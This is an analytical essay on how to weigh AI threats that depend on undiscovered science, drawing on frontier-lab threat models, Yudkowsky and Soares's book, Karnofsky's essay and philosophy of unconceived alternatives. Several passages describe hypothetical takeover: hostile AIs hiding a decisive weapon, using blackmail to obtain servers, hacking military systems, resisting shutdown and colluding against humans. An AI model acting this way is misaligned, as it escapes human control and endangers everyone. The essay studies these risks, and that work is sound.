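# How to reason about AI threats that depend on undiscovered science

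## What counts as an undiscovered capability

An undiscovered capability is something that the laws of nature permit but nobody yet knows how to do. For example, an air conditioner would have worked in the eleventh century, but nobody knew how to build one. Some writers on AI risk argue that a very capable AI could find such methods and use them against people. They usually have in mind a superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including science. Nobody can inspect a method that nobody has found, so it is unclear how much weight companies and governments should give this argument when planning their defences.

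The question is pressing in late 2026 because AI systems do a growing share of research, and this year they settled mathematical problems that had been open for decades. In August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it was preparing.

### Threat models and the means they list

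A threat model is an explicit account of who or what could cause a harm, by which means, and what would stop it. AI developers adopted the practice from computer security and national security. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, describes two starting points in its report *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). Analysts can start from a catastrophe, such as the release of a biological weapon, and ask how AI could help someone cause it, or they can start from what a model can do and ask how that could lead to harm. Either way, they try to trace a path from the model to the harm in enough detail to guide tests and safeguards.

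The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's rules for handling its most dangerous models, gives one example. The actor is a novice with basic technical training. The means is a known biological or chemical weapon, made with meaningfully more help from an AI than the tools of 2021 could offer. The harm is more frequent terrorist attacks. OpenAI requires two protections against this threat: security controls around the model and, before release, safeguards against misuse.

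Such work produces short, similar lists. The Frontier Model Forum finds agreement forming on three domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and AI systems that act on their own against human intentions. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's Code of Practice requires AI developers to always assess four risks: CBRN weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists the same four. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) covers six, including environmental and geopolitical risk. Most of these are harms people have already done to one another. Autonomous AI behaviour has no historical precedent, but anyone can picture an AI that resists being switched off.

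The lists omit undiscovered methods because of the criteria used to compile them. OpenAI tracks a danger closely only if it meets five criteria, including that someone can identify a causal pathway to severe harm and that someone can build or adopt a test for the ability in question. A method that nobody has thought of fails both, however dangerous it might be. The company's governance framework, which it wrote to satisfy Californian and European law, likewise covers "foreseeable and material" risks. The Frontier Model Forum adds that developers have limited evidence even about the pathways they can name, and that they do not want to become "overly speculative". These rules are sensible for deciding what to test before the next release, but they are a poor guide to how much danger lies outside the lists, because they exclude that danger before anyone tries to estimate it.

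Some provisions do cover threats that have not been specified in advance. OpenAI sets its critical threshold for biology at a model that can help an expert develop a "highly dangerous novel threat vector", and says it would halt development at that point until it had specified adequate safeguards. The threshold indicates roughly how bad the weapon would be but leaves open how it would work. OpenAI's first set of rules, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, also set up a workstream to look for "unknown unknowns". The European code requires developers to look for other systemic risks besides the four it specifies, and the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* invokes the precautionary principle where scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment.

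### Five grades of knowledge

The word "undiscovered" can cover quite different degrees of ignorance. It helps to separate five grades.

1. People already do it. Anyone with a telephone can talk to someone on another continent.
2. People have described what it would do and how it would work, but nobody has built it. A house is in this state when the architect has finished the drawings and the builder has not started to dig.
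3. People can imagine what it would do, but nobody knows how to achieve it. Everyone understands what a cure for the common cold would be. Nobody has a recipe for one.
4. Nobody has imagined it. No one can give a present example, for obvious reasons, but the past has plenty. In 1900 no hospital director worried that a stranger abroad might scramble the patient records and demand money for the key. Without computers the worry would have made no sense.
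5. It could work only if the known laws of nature are wrong. A car that runs for ever without fuel or any other source of energy belongs here.

The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke similarly distinguished easily foreseen inventions from very unexpected ones. The Technium's *Expected and Unexpected Inventions* recounts that he thought the automobile was easy to foresee because everyone could imagine a carriage without a horse. In a talk about technological futures, Clarke also warned that some inventions, perhaps ones already made, could affect society more than any prophet could imagine.

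Whether something belongs in the third grade or the fourth depends on how broadly it is described. Extortion is ancient, so if the attack on the hospital is described only as extortion, people could have imagined it in 1900. The same goes for entries on a threat list. "Cyberattack" already covers many attacks that nobody has yet devised. A broader entry would cover even more, but defenders would learn less from it about what to do.

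Disputes about undiscovered science mainly concern the third and fourth grades, because when a method or a full design for one exists, people can examine each step and argue about the weak points. The argument for taking unknown methods seriously does not require new laws of physics. Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, assumes a system that outperforms people at virtually any cognitive task but is still constrained by physics, chemistry and computational complexity.

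### Functions, limits and lead times

A function is what a capability achieves, such as sending messages without wires. A route is the mechanism that achieves it, such as radio waves or flashes of light. An objection to one route may not rule out the function. For example, showing that no pigeon can carry a letter across the Atlantic doesn't show that no ship can. An unconceived alternative is a serious possibility that fits the evidence but that nobody has thought of yet. Very often it is a second route to a familiar function.

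A physical limit is a maximum, derived from the laws of nature, on what any device or agent can do. For example, an engine that takes in heat at temperature *T*<sub>h</sub> and gives off waste heat at *T*<sub>c</sub>, both in kelvin, can turn at most the fraction 1 − *T*<sub>c</sub>/*T*<sub>h</sub> of that heat into work. If *T*<sub>h</sub> is 600 kelvin and *T*<sub>c</sub> is 300, the maximum is one half, which better engineering can approach but not exceed. A limit of technique, by contrast, applies only to the techniques that people have or can foresee. In an essay that the website Fabius Maximus (2017) reposted under the title *Arthur C. Clarke*, Clarke pointed out that things impossible with those techniques may become easy after a scientific breakthrough.

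A ceiling is a level that no agent can exceed. A floor is a level known to be possible, usually because something has already reached it, and it may be far below the ceiling. Birds showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before aeroplanes existed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, cites the molecular machinery of living cells as proof that at least some kinds of atomically precise manufacturing are possible. Tests of AI models also establish floors. OpenAI treats a one-time test of a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model may do in real use, since people may later find better ways to draw those abilities out. One success is enough to establish a floor, but establishing a ceiling requires a law that holds without exception and a correct account of what the law applies to.

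The margin of safety is the distance between what a harm requires and the most that a limit allows. Full sunlight delivers about 1,000 watts to a square metre of ground. A device that lives on the sunlight from one square metre therefore cannot put out more than 1,000 watts for long, and if some harm needs a steady million watts, the device falls short by a factor of a thousand. If the harm needs 500 watts, the limit is just as true and protects nobody. The sum also rests on a closed list assumption, that is, the assumption that the calculation has included every process that matters. A fuel tank inside the device would spoil it. (OpenAI also writes of "safety margins", but in its case these are a policy of caution: the company has treated models as over a threshold when it could not show that they were under it.)

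A complete assignment of probabilities must give some share to a catch-all, the entry for "something not on this list". A mechanic looking at a car that won't start might put 60 per cent on the battery, 20 on the starter motor and 15 on the fuel supply, leaving 5 for everything else. If the named causes added up to 100, the mechanic would be claiming, perhaps without noticing, that no other cause exists. The right share is much harder to estimate for AI threats. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* ends its long list of challenges with the remark that the technological developments nobody has imagined "might be most of them". That may well be right, but the share for a catch-all of threats also depends on how many of those developments would be dangerous, which the remark doesn't address.

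Lead time is the time from the key discovery to a working use. It consists of thought, experiment and manufacture, which an AI may speed up very unevenly. Suppose a technology needs four years of thought, three of experiment and three of manufacture. If an AI speeds up only the thinking, by a factor of a hundred, the thinking takes about two weeks, but the whole process still takes a little over six years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts that experiments and equipment would slow things down, and that some trials, such as those of drugs in people, are hard to speed up. It still considers a century of technological progress within a decade more likely than not, because abundant AI labour could design much better experiments, replace some of them with simulations and eventually run others with robots, and because fields such as mathematics need few experiments. How far these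 reasons apply to a particular weapon depends on how much of its lead time is thought.

### Two errors to avoid

A threat model with no catch-all category in effect treats whatever nobody has listed as impossible, though few people would defend that assumption openly. Nielsen discusses a more explicit version of it, the intuition that there can be no "recipe for ruin", a technology cheap and easy enough for almost anyone to make and capable of killing most of humanity. He thinks this intuition rests on a feeling that large effects need large causes, and he offers fire as a counterexample. One person can start a fire for nothing and cause millions or even billions of dollars in damage. By an estimate he cites, the United States spent $273 billion on fire protection in 2014 and still lost $55 billion to fire. Fire shows that great destruction need not be expensive, but it gives no reason to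 think that something far worse is just as cheap, and Nielsen says that nobody yet knows of a recipe for ruin.

The opposite error is to treat the unlisted threat as certain. It usually starts from a mere possibility argument, which draws a practical conclusion from the fact that something might happen. For example, someone may argue that we should plan as if a superintelligence will find some unknown weapon, because no one has shown that it could not. The same reasoning would have us count on it finding an unknown defence, since no one has ruled that out either. To justify a plan, we need some reason to think that one outcome is more likely than the other, or that being wrong about it would do more harm.

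Nielsen describes a long correspondence with an acquaintance he greatly respects about whether the world contains such dangerous technologies. Nielsen suspects it does, while his acquaintance thinks it extremely unlikely. Neither could prove his view to the other because, Nielsen says, the question is too far from existing evidence.

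## The argument from unknown science and the main objection

People who expect a superintelligence to find dangerous unknown methods usually argue from the gaps in knowledge between past centuries and our own. Their standard example is the air conditioner. Someone in the eleventh century who wanted to cool a house could have thought of building it in the shade or running cold river water through the rooms, both of which would have helped. Even a perfect drawing of an air conditioner would have been useless to them, and they would sensibly have chosen the river, because they didn't know that compressing a gas heats it, that letting it expand cools it, or that electricity can drive a motor.

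Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, uses this example to define a "strongly cognitively uncontainable" agent. Such an agent knows facts that we lack and can use them to form strategies that we would not recognise as successful even if we saw them in advance. Many agents can surprise us without meeting this definition. Nobody could predict every move of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, because anyone who could would have played as well as Deep Blue. But chess players knew all the rules that made its moves work, and could study a move afterwards until they understood it. Strong uncontainability is a bigger problem than unpredictability for anyone who hopes to keep an AI safe by reviewing its plans, because the reviewer could read a whole plan and still not see what it would do.

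Whether an agent is uncontainable depends on the domain it acts in. At noughts and crosses, even a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy. But Arbital points out that a computer playing the game is also a physical object, so it may have options beyond the nine squares its designers had in mind. If it could switch its transistors so that they worked as a radio, it might reach the internet and offer a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent in the face.

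Outside such games, the case for strong uncontainability begins with how much people don't know. Human psychology is complicated, and many of the tricks that work on it came as a surprise. People in the tenth century could not have anticipated the methods of the twentieth, although human brains were much the same in both. It would also be odd if ours were the first generation to have the laws of nature completely right.

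The main objection starts from well-established science. Chemists have measured the rules of chemistry very precisely and know why they hold, so they can be confident that no intelligence will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. (Some people also treat the absence of visible alien civilisations as weak evidence against surprises such as faster-than-light travel.) The point about lead is correct, but it rules out only one way of making gold, because nuclear reactions can turn other elements into gold. Someone who knew all of chemistry but no nuclear physics would have wrongly concluded that this was impossible.

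### The argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the best-known recent version of the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They expect a fight between humanity and a superintelligence to go like a fight between a cavalry regiment of 1825 and a modern army. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book by Kraus (2025), reports two of their reasons. The AI could use parts of science that people do not yet understand, and it could think thousands of times faster than people because transistors switch much faster than neurons fire.

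Yudkowsky and Soares use chess to explain how they can be confident of the result without knowing the method. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), we can be sure that the chess program Stockfish will beat any human without knowing which moves it will play. They call the details of the future "hard calls" and the overall outcome an "easy call". *Resources for Part II*, a page of the book's online supplement, applies this distinction to the AI takeover story in the middle of the book. They do not present the story as a prediction, because a handful of plausible choices is enough to make any single path unlikely. If each of ten steps has an 80 per cent chance of going as described, the whole sequence has a chance of about 11 per cent. But many other paths may lead to the same outcome. If an AI had ten independent paths to victory, each with a 10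 per cent chance, at least one would work about 65 per cent of the time.

The argument depends heavily on the paths being independent. If all ten need a laboratory that will make whatever the AI orders, one good rule for laboratories could block all ten. Anyone who argues that there must be some way to win therefore has to explain why the possible ways don't share a weak point. The chess comparison has a similar gap. People trust Stockfish to win because they have watched chess programs win thousands of games, under fixed rules and with equal pieces on each side. Nobody has watched a superintelligence fight a civilisation, and the two sides would not start equal. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* argues that some positions have no winning path however clever the player is, and that numbers and resources count for more as games become more complicated.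 On this view, a superintelligence playing the strategy game StarCraft might win easily from an equal start but have no way to win after a minor change to the starting position.

The book's conclusion does not depend on any particular unknown technology. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say that a superintelligence would most likely find something at least as powerful as nanotechnology, meaning machines at the scale of molecules. But they add that this guess "isn't critical", because humanity would lose even without any such technology. Accordingly, the AI in their takeover story uses a virus and has no general ability to build things atom by atom. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* describes the virus as spreading easily, seeming mild and causing hundreds of rare cancers, so that people turn to the AI for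 cures. Molecular machines appear in the last chapter of the story, where the AI pushes its technology to the physical limits. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call that chapter their best guess about what is physically possible.

So they think that an AI would probably find an overwhelming technology, and also that it would win without one. The second claim is easier to defend, but it still depends partly on unknown science, because nobody knows how to make this virus. Since people know what a virus is, they can at least imagine, discuss and guard against this undiscovered capability.

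Yudkowsky and Soares also believe that most of the work of invention is thinking. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, they grant that the need for data may slow an AI down, but they expect it to matter less than people suppose. They point out that Einstein worked out relativity from very few observations. Kraus accepts that simulations and better experiments could greatly speed up research, but doubts that they would make it easy to invent something like microscopic self-replicating factories, especially for an AI only moderately better than people. Einstein's task was also easier in one respect, because he only had to describe nature correctly, while someone who wants to use a weapon also has to build it.

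### Arguing from mere possibility

The main objection is that all this amounts to a mere possibility argument. The philosopher Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, gave such arguments their name and examined them during an earlier debate about nanotechnology. Enthusiasts promised cures and cheap energy, critics feared mind control and runaway machines, and nobody knew whether any of the devices were feasible. Risk analysts could not help much. They are good at estimating the chance of a well-defined accident, such as a bomb going off by mistake, but here nobody could say what the devices would look like. What remained was a bare pattern of argument:

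- *A* can lead to *B*.
- *B* would be bad.
- So we should not do *A*.

In the positive version, we should do *A* because *B* would be good. Both versions are weak because anyone can produce as many such arguments as they like. Almost any action could start a quarrel that ends in a war, and so could almost any failure to act. A danger that applies equally to every option gives no reason to prefer one of them. Hansson warns against considering only the possibilities that someone happens to have raised, and against picking the ones that suit a view already held.

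Some of these arguments are still good. Suppose a visitor to an arms factory picks up a new pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Someone tells him to stop because it might be loaded. He should obviously listen, even though nobody has any reason to think it is loaded. Hansson contrasts this with a proposal to stop research on tiny devices that would carry drugs to a diseased organ, because they might turn out to be toxic after years of use. This argument is much less persuasive because the devices might also work better than existing treatments, so patients may lose a great deal if the research stops, whereas the visitor loses nothing by putting the pistol down. Superintelligence is like the pistol in that the harm could be very bad, but like the drug devices in that people might give up a lot by avoiding it.

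Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, describes how a speaker can begin with "if this technology becomes possible" and end by demanding immediate attention, as though the possibility were a certainty. For example, if doctors could abolish ageing, it would be fair to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. But some people go on to treat anyone who doubts the research today as an accomplice to murder. A sentence such as "it will use something we cannot even imagine" likewise leaves out the conditions that the argument from unknown science depends on: someone builds a superintelligence, it turns against people, a decisive unknown weapon exists, and the AI can make that weapon before anyone stops it.

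Nordmann thinks that ethical concern is scarce and that people should not direct it at remote futures while present technologies need attention. He also objects to writers who shift the burden of proof, and one of his examples is about AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that anyone who pictured 2050 without human-level AI was making a big assumption, so people should consider that such machines might exist by then. Nordmann took this to mean that we must take seriously anything we can't be sure is impossible. The example has aged badly, because AI systems now do a growing share of research and anyone who prepared for them in 2007 used the time well. Nordmann was still right that "nobody has ruled it out" was a poor reason to prepare. There were better reasons, such as the steady growth of computing power, though he distrusted people who extended that trend to the rest of technology.

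Several critics of Yudkowsky and Soares complain that their book uses stories in place of evidence. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, say that it relies on parables and offers no theory that data could refute. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* calls its case "a daisy chain of thought experiments", and Collier, in *More Was Possible*, finds its thesis "selectively permeable to evidence". Barnett and colleagues, who run an AI company, are mostly concerned with what goals AIs will have, and Collier with how suddenly AIs will improve. But the complaint is stronger still when applied to unknown weapons. If a biologist shows that a proposed virus would not work, a defender of the argument can reply that a superintelligence would think of a better one, and can give the same reply to every later objection. Eventually the case rests on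 a method that nobody has described, and no experiment can count against it.

The defender does have a point. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, Yudkowsky and Soares observe that the many unworkable aircraft designs of the seventeenth century did not show that flight was impossible. But inventors of the time could see from birds that flight was possible. Anyone who still believes in an unknown weapon after the known candidates fail needs a comparable reason to think such a weapon is possible.

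### Two tests for the unknown weapon

Hansson offers two tests for separating better mere possibility arguments from worse ones. We can apply them to the argument that we should not build a superintelligence because it may find a decisive weapon that we cannot foresee.

To apply the test of alternative effects, we check whether the same action might just as plausibly have an opposite effect that matters at least as much. A brain implant might let someone control another person's behaviour, for example, but it might also let a disabled person move again. Similarly, a superintelligence might find a defence that nobody can foresee, or a cure for a disease that would otherwise kill millions. If we know only that these effects are possible, we can't call the weapon more plausible than the defence, so the argument fails. But this doesn't mean that we should build the AI. Hansson notes that when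 the two effects matter equally, the counterargument only removes a reason against acting.

We need other facts to break the tie. One is that extinction is permanent, whereas delaying a superintelligence that would have been safe postpones its benefits, although some people will die waiting for them. Another is that a defence may have to reach everybody in time, while an attacker may need only one opening. The attacker does not always have this advantage, because some defences, such as handwashing, work against threats that nobody has identified.

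The test of alternative causes is to check whether the bad outcome would be just as possible without the action. Hansson applies it to the fear of a "nano divide", in which nanotechnology widens the gap between rich and poor. Any useful new technology might do that, so the fear is no particular reason to avoid nanotechnology. Human scientists might also find a decisive weapon that nobody foresaw. If the worry is only that research may turn up something terrible, it applies to research in general and is no reason to single out AI.

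But AI research differs from human research in who would learn of a dangerous discovery and who would survive its use. A physicist who discovers a dangerous effect usually has colleagues, students and rivals, some of whom will soon know about it too. The physicist would also die if someone used the discovery to kill everyone. A superintelligence might make the discovery years before anyone else, tell nobody and survive the result. The argument therefore passes the test in a more specific version, which is that a superintelligence might find a decisive weapon first, keep it secret and have a motive to use it.

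This version makes more claims, so critics have more to attack, but evidence can also bear on each of them. Hansson describes an everyday argument that improves in the same way, by becoming more specific. One person says that cigarettes can kill you, and another replies that the newspapers say the same about eggs and milk. The first then points out that smoking kills about half of smokers early. Nobody has a comparable figure for unknown weapons.

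### When only one side has the knowledge

Unknown defences cancel out unknown weapons only if the defenders get those defences. Suppose a burglar learns that a common lock opens with a bent spoon. A better lock is on sale, but a householder who doesn't know she needs it has no reason to buy it. Likewise, if a hostile AI is the only one to discover both a weapon and its antidote, it can keep both to itself. If the AI works for people, or if several AIs of similar ability serve different groups, the defenders may find the antidote too.

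The danger therefore depends heavily on who makes the discoveries first and what they want to do with them. Kraus points out that by the time a superintelligence appears, billions of other capable AI agents may exist, and they could resist it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people would not know how to steer those agents either, and that the agents might cooperate with one another and exclude humans. Kraus answers that steering them may be easier than Yudkowsky and Soares think, and need not be perfect to prevent collusion on that scale. Complete knowledge of possible weapons would not settle this disagreement, because it is about the motives of AI systems. In a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to the review, Collier makes the related point that taking over the world is "a two-place function", meaning that what happens depends on how people and other AIs respond as well as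 on how clever the AI is.

The reviewer for The Argument, who faults other steps in the book, finds this one convincing because of her experience as a parent. Young children try to trick one parent about what the other said, without realising that parents can text each other or knowing what else will give them away. This is a good example of how an ordinary method can be unthinkable to someone who knows less. But the parents' advantage isn't only knowledge, since they also own the house, the phones and the car keys. The comparison with the cavalry of 1825 has the same complication, because the modern army brings tanks, fuel and ammunition as well as knowledge. A modern general who arrived in 1825 with only knowledge would first have to persuade someone to build a factory. A new superintelligence would be closer to that general's position, although it could think much faster and write to millions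 of people at once.

### Arguing from means already understood

Holden Karnofsky tries to avoid the dispute about unknown science. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, he supposes that AIs are only about as capable as people and asks whether they could still overthrow humanity if they cooperated. He assumes the hostile motive and leaves the reasons for it to other essays. The danger he describes comes from the number of AIs. Because training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, he estimates that the computers used to create the first human-level system could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. That would be over a hundred times the personnel of the United States armed forces and roughly 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent computers to run more copies.

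Karnofsky expects the AIs to prepare for the obvious human response, switching off their computers, by securing some machines of their own. They might use payment, persuasion or blackmail to get people to rent servers for them, or make a company believe that its computers were busy with its own work. They could then build robots, break into military systems and develop weapons. He thinks a "balance of power" between AI systems would not protect people if the systems sided with one another, because the outcome would then depend on the total strength of AIs against that of humans.

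This argument gives defenders many more specific steps to guard against. Companies can check what their servers are doing, banks can look into unexplained income, and laboratories can refuse suspicious orders. The argument also does better on Hansson's test of alternative causes, since no human conspiracy could add several hundred million skilled workers in a year. But it requires a huge number of AIs to cooperate without anyone stopping them, whereas a single superintelligence with a decisive weapon might not need any allies. It is also poor support for the claim that defence is hopeless, because people who can name each step may be able to block it. It still involves some undiscovered capabilities, because Karnofsky's AIs also research advanced weapons, including biological ones, and some of what they found would presumably be new.

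Someone who accepts his argument can worry about AI without deciding how many unknown weapons exist. The number matters more as defences improve. A hostile AI has little need of an unknown method while the known ones still work, but once defenders have blocked those, most of the remaining danger will come from methods nobody has listed.

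## Unconceived alternatives in science and in threat lists

Defenders who find that no known way of making a weapon works may conclude that nobody can make it. Philosophers call this eliminative inference. You list the possible answers, rule out all but one and accept what is left, as a detective does with suspects. This works well as long as the right answer is on the list. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues in *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science* (2015) that scientists have repeatedly left serious possibilities off the list because nobody had thought of them.

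The French physicist Pierre Duhem had a similar worry about light in the early twentieth century. Physicists had long disagreed about whether light was a stream of particles or a wave. The particle theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and the wave theory implied the reverse. Léon Foucault's experiment favoured the wave theory, and some people thought this settled the matter. Duhem objected that refuting the particle theory would prove the wave theory only if there were no third possibility, and he asked, "Shall we ever dare to assert that no other hypothesis is imaginable?" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*). Physicists later adopted a third account, quantum theory, in which light behaves in some ways like a wave and in others like particles.

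It is always possible that some alternative exists. A demon might be deceiving us about everything, for instance, but that gives us no more reason to doubt physics than to doubt that we had breakfast. Many philosophers therefore ask doubters to produce an actual rival theory before anyone worries about it. Stanford's answer is that history gives us reason to expect serious rivals even when nobody can produce one. *A conceptual problem for Stanford's New Induction* sets out his argument in four steps:

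1. In certain fields, scientists have repeatedly accepted a theory without thinking of a serious alternative.
2. So they are probably not good at thinking of all the serious alternatives in those fields.
3. Eliminative inference is reliable only when people can think of all the serious alternatives.
4. So in those fields, scientists probably can't make reliable eliminative inferences.

The third step requires considering only "all of the most likely, plausible, or reasonable alternatives", as quoted by Konstantinou (2022) in *Kyle Stanford, "The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives"*. A mechanic who knows cars usually meets this condition, and Stanford accepts that everyday eliminative inferences are often sound. His evidence for the first step comes from fields much further from daily experience. Doctors, for example, successively blamed disease on an imbalance of bodily fluids, bad air,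 contagion and germs.

An older argument is that most past theories turned out to be false, so ours probably will too. People can reply that our theories are much better than the old ones. Stanford's version is harder to answer this way because it is about scientists' ability to think of alternative theories. Today's theories may be far more accurate than Darwin's theory of heredity, but that doesn't mean today's biologists are more imaginative than Darwin was.

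### Darwin's theory of heredity

Heredity is the case Stanford has studied most closely, including in the article *Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (2006). In 1868 Darwin proposed that every cell in the body throws off tiny particles, called gemmules, which circulate, multiply by dividing and collect in the reproductive cells. In the offspring, they direct the growth of the new body. On this theory, called pangenesis, children resemble their parents because they receive their parents' gemmules, some animals can regrow a lost limb because gemmules gather at the wound, and a grandparent's features can reappear because gemmules can lie dormant for generations. The theory also explained how offspring could inherit changes that a parent's body underwent during its life, as Darwin believed they did.

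In Darwin's theory of pangenesis, a mother's nose helps to cause her child's nose by shedding the gemmules that build it. But the same inherited material could instead have caused both noses, just as two cakes can be alike because they were made from the same recipe. Modern genetics gives this second explanation. According to Novick and Scholl, in *Presume It Not*, Darwin never saw that such a theory could explain the facts as well as his own did, even after Francis Galton presented one. In private he was sure that if pangenesis failed, it would one day reappear under another name.

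Novick and Scholl agree that Darwin made this mistake, but point out that other biologists mostly didn't accept his theory. The English critic George Henry Lewes thought it a useful way to group the facts, but complained that every part of it was an inference. The Italian botanist Federico Delpino counted four unknowns in it, starting with the existence of gemmules. Both wanted evidence, beyond the theory's ability to explain heredity, that gemmules existed and could do what Darwin said. Later biologists met this standard with experiments that linked inherited differences to chromosomes and then to nucleic acids. *The Darwin of pangenesis* (2010) notes that Darwin first formulated his theory in the 1840s and that it no longer fitted the cell science of the 1860s.

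So the case is better evidence about Darwin than about biologists in general. The critics' caution kept them from believing something false, but they still didn't know what the right theory was. Someone who defends against unknown weapons can likewise be right to doubt that a threat list is complete without knowing what to add to it.

### Replies to Stanford

Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don't know can't hurt you*, grants that scientists routinely fail to think of the theories that will replace their own. He argues that this doesn't make all their knowledge doubtful, because parts of a theory can survive when the rest is abandoned. Physicists in the early twentieth century disagreed about what electrons were, but they all believed in negative charge and could manipulate it precisely in experiments. Augustin-Jean Fresnel thought that light was a vibration in a substance called the ether.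 Physicists later gave up the ether but kept his equations for how much light a surface reflects. Chakravartty therefore suggests that we trust the properties that scientists can control in detail. Scientists never had such control over gemmules, the particles that Darwin thought carried heredity.

Stanford had already objected that similar views save so little of each theory that little is gained by defending them, and that people can identify the lasting parts only in hindsight. Chakravartty's test does at least let us choose the parts in advance. But we can use it only to decide which entries on a list to trust, and the list can still be incomplete even if every entry is trustworthy. Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, defends Stanford on a related point, arguing that the problem helps explain why science falls short when it does.

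Other critics say that scientists search for alternatives better than they used to. Peter Godfrey-Smith and Patrick Forber argue that a community may find alternatives that none of its members would find alone, and that today's scientific communities are larger and better connected. Ruhmkorff's *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* also examines the objection that individual scientists' failure to conceive of alternatives doesn't imply that the community failed too.

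Stanford answers that searching better isn't enough, because scientists would have to be close to finding everything, and that science has become more conservative. Early gentlemen scientists could pursue almost any idea, but modern ones must persuade a panel of established colleagues to pay for the work. In one experiment he cites, reviewers rated invented studies of conventional treatments above equally strong ones of unorthodox treatments. At the US National Institutes of Health, researchers under 40 won more than half of the competitive research grants in 1980 but fewer than 17 per cent in 2003. Large projects also leave junior scientists less freedom to choose their own questions.

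This is good evidence that the system favours familiar ideas, but it doesn't measure how many serious theories scientists miss. Stanford admits that it is hard to weigh these changes against the benefits of a bigger and more diverse community. For threat lists, adding searchers helps most when they search in different places. If ten AI companies agree on a list of dangers, they may have searched thoroughly or all read the same few reports.

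It is also unclear what counts as a serious alternative. *A conceptual problem for Stanford's New Induction* considers three answers. If the alternative has to be one that could really be true, most of Stanford's examples drop out, because we now think the intermediate theories were false. Each field is left with one missed alternative, the theory we hold today. The same thing happens if the alternative has to be plausible to today's scientists. If it has to be one that scientists at the time would have found plausible, someone has to show that they would have taken it seriously. An eighteenth-century physicist might have thought quantum theory absurd, since the experiments that support it were still far in the future. Heredity is a better example, because Galton offered his theory while Darwin was still alive.

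Stanford does not claim to have a rule for telling safe eliminations from unsafe ones. Marshall's seminar handout *Stanford* (2021) quotes him as calling this "one of the hardest problems facing the contemporary philosophy of science".

### When nobody can find an alternative

If many capable people look for an alternative and fail, that may itself be evidence that there isn't one. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, show when this reasoning works. They were interested in theories such as string theory, which physicists may be unable to test for a long time. Let *T* mean that a theory agrees with all past and future observations, and let *F* mean that scientists have looked hard for an alternative and found none. They prove that, under fairly weak assumptions,

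*P*(*T* | *F*) > *P*(*T*).

The unknown number of alternatives links *F* and *T*. If there are few, scientists are more likely to fail to find one, and the theory they already have is more likely to be right. The proof assumes both of these effects, and that the difficulty of the search does not depend on the number of alternatives. It holds even if there may be infinitely many alternatives, as long as we are not certain that there are.

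But *F* can also be evidence that the problem is too hard for the people working on it. Suppose guards are searching a vault for hidden weaknesses. They start out thinking it equally likely that the vault has none or five and, separately, equally likely that it is easy or hard to inspect. If there are five, they would miss them all 20 per cent of the time in an easy vault and 90 per cent of the time in a hard one. They find nothing. The chance that the vault has no weakness rises from 50 to about 65 per cent, and the chance that it is hard to inspect rises from 50 to about 61 per cent. If they had known from the start that it was hard to inspect, finding nothing would have raised the chance of no weakness only to about 53 per cent.

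A search that is hard for people may be easy for a superintelligence that is a much better scientist. If so, a failed human search is weak evidence that no method exists, and the superintelligence may still find one.

Philosophers also disagree about how strong the argument is in science. *Dawid et al.'s [2015] no alternatives argument* objects that it can't persuade someone who doubts that a theory can gain support without being tested. Tushar Menon objected that it gives a theory significant support only if people start with implausible estimates of how many alternatives there are. *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* replies that suitable estimates are reasonable in a successful field. Dawid and colleagues suggest using a track record. If similar theories from the same research programme have often passed later tests, those theories probably had few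 alternatives. A bank could likewise check how often burglars got into vaults that its guards had approved, but nobody has such a record for defences against a superintelligence.

### From theories to threats

The argument "we checked every route and none works, so we are safe" has the same form as Duhem's example. It assumes that the list includes every route that could work, and showing that each listed route fails does not establish this. Stanford's cases give reason to doubt the assumption, since even excellent scientists missed possibilities that later seemed obvious.

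Buonocore, Margoni and Pero (2023), in *Conceiving the Inconceivable*, distinguish alternatives that scientists could have conceived from those they could not yet conceive. The difference affects what might help defenders. Darwin had what he needed to think of a common cause, so a good colleague might have helped him, as Galton tried to. A hospital director in 1900 could not have foreseen an attack on computer records, even with a colleague's help. Wolpert (2022), in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, suggests that some science may be beyond human minds because evolution gave us only the abilities our ancestors needed to survive. That may be so, but people discovered quantum physics, which our ancestors did not need to survive.

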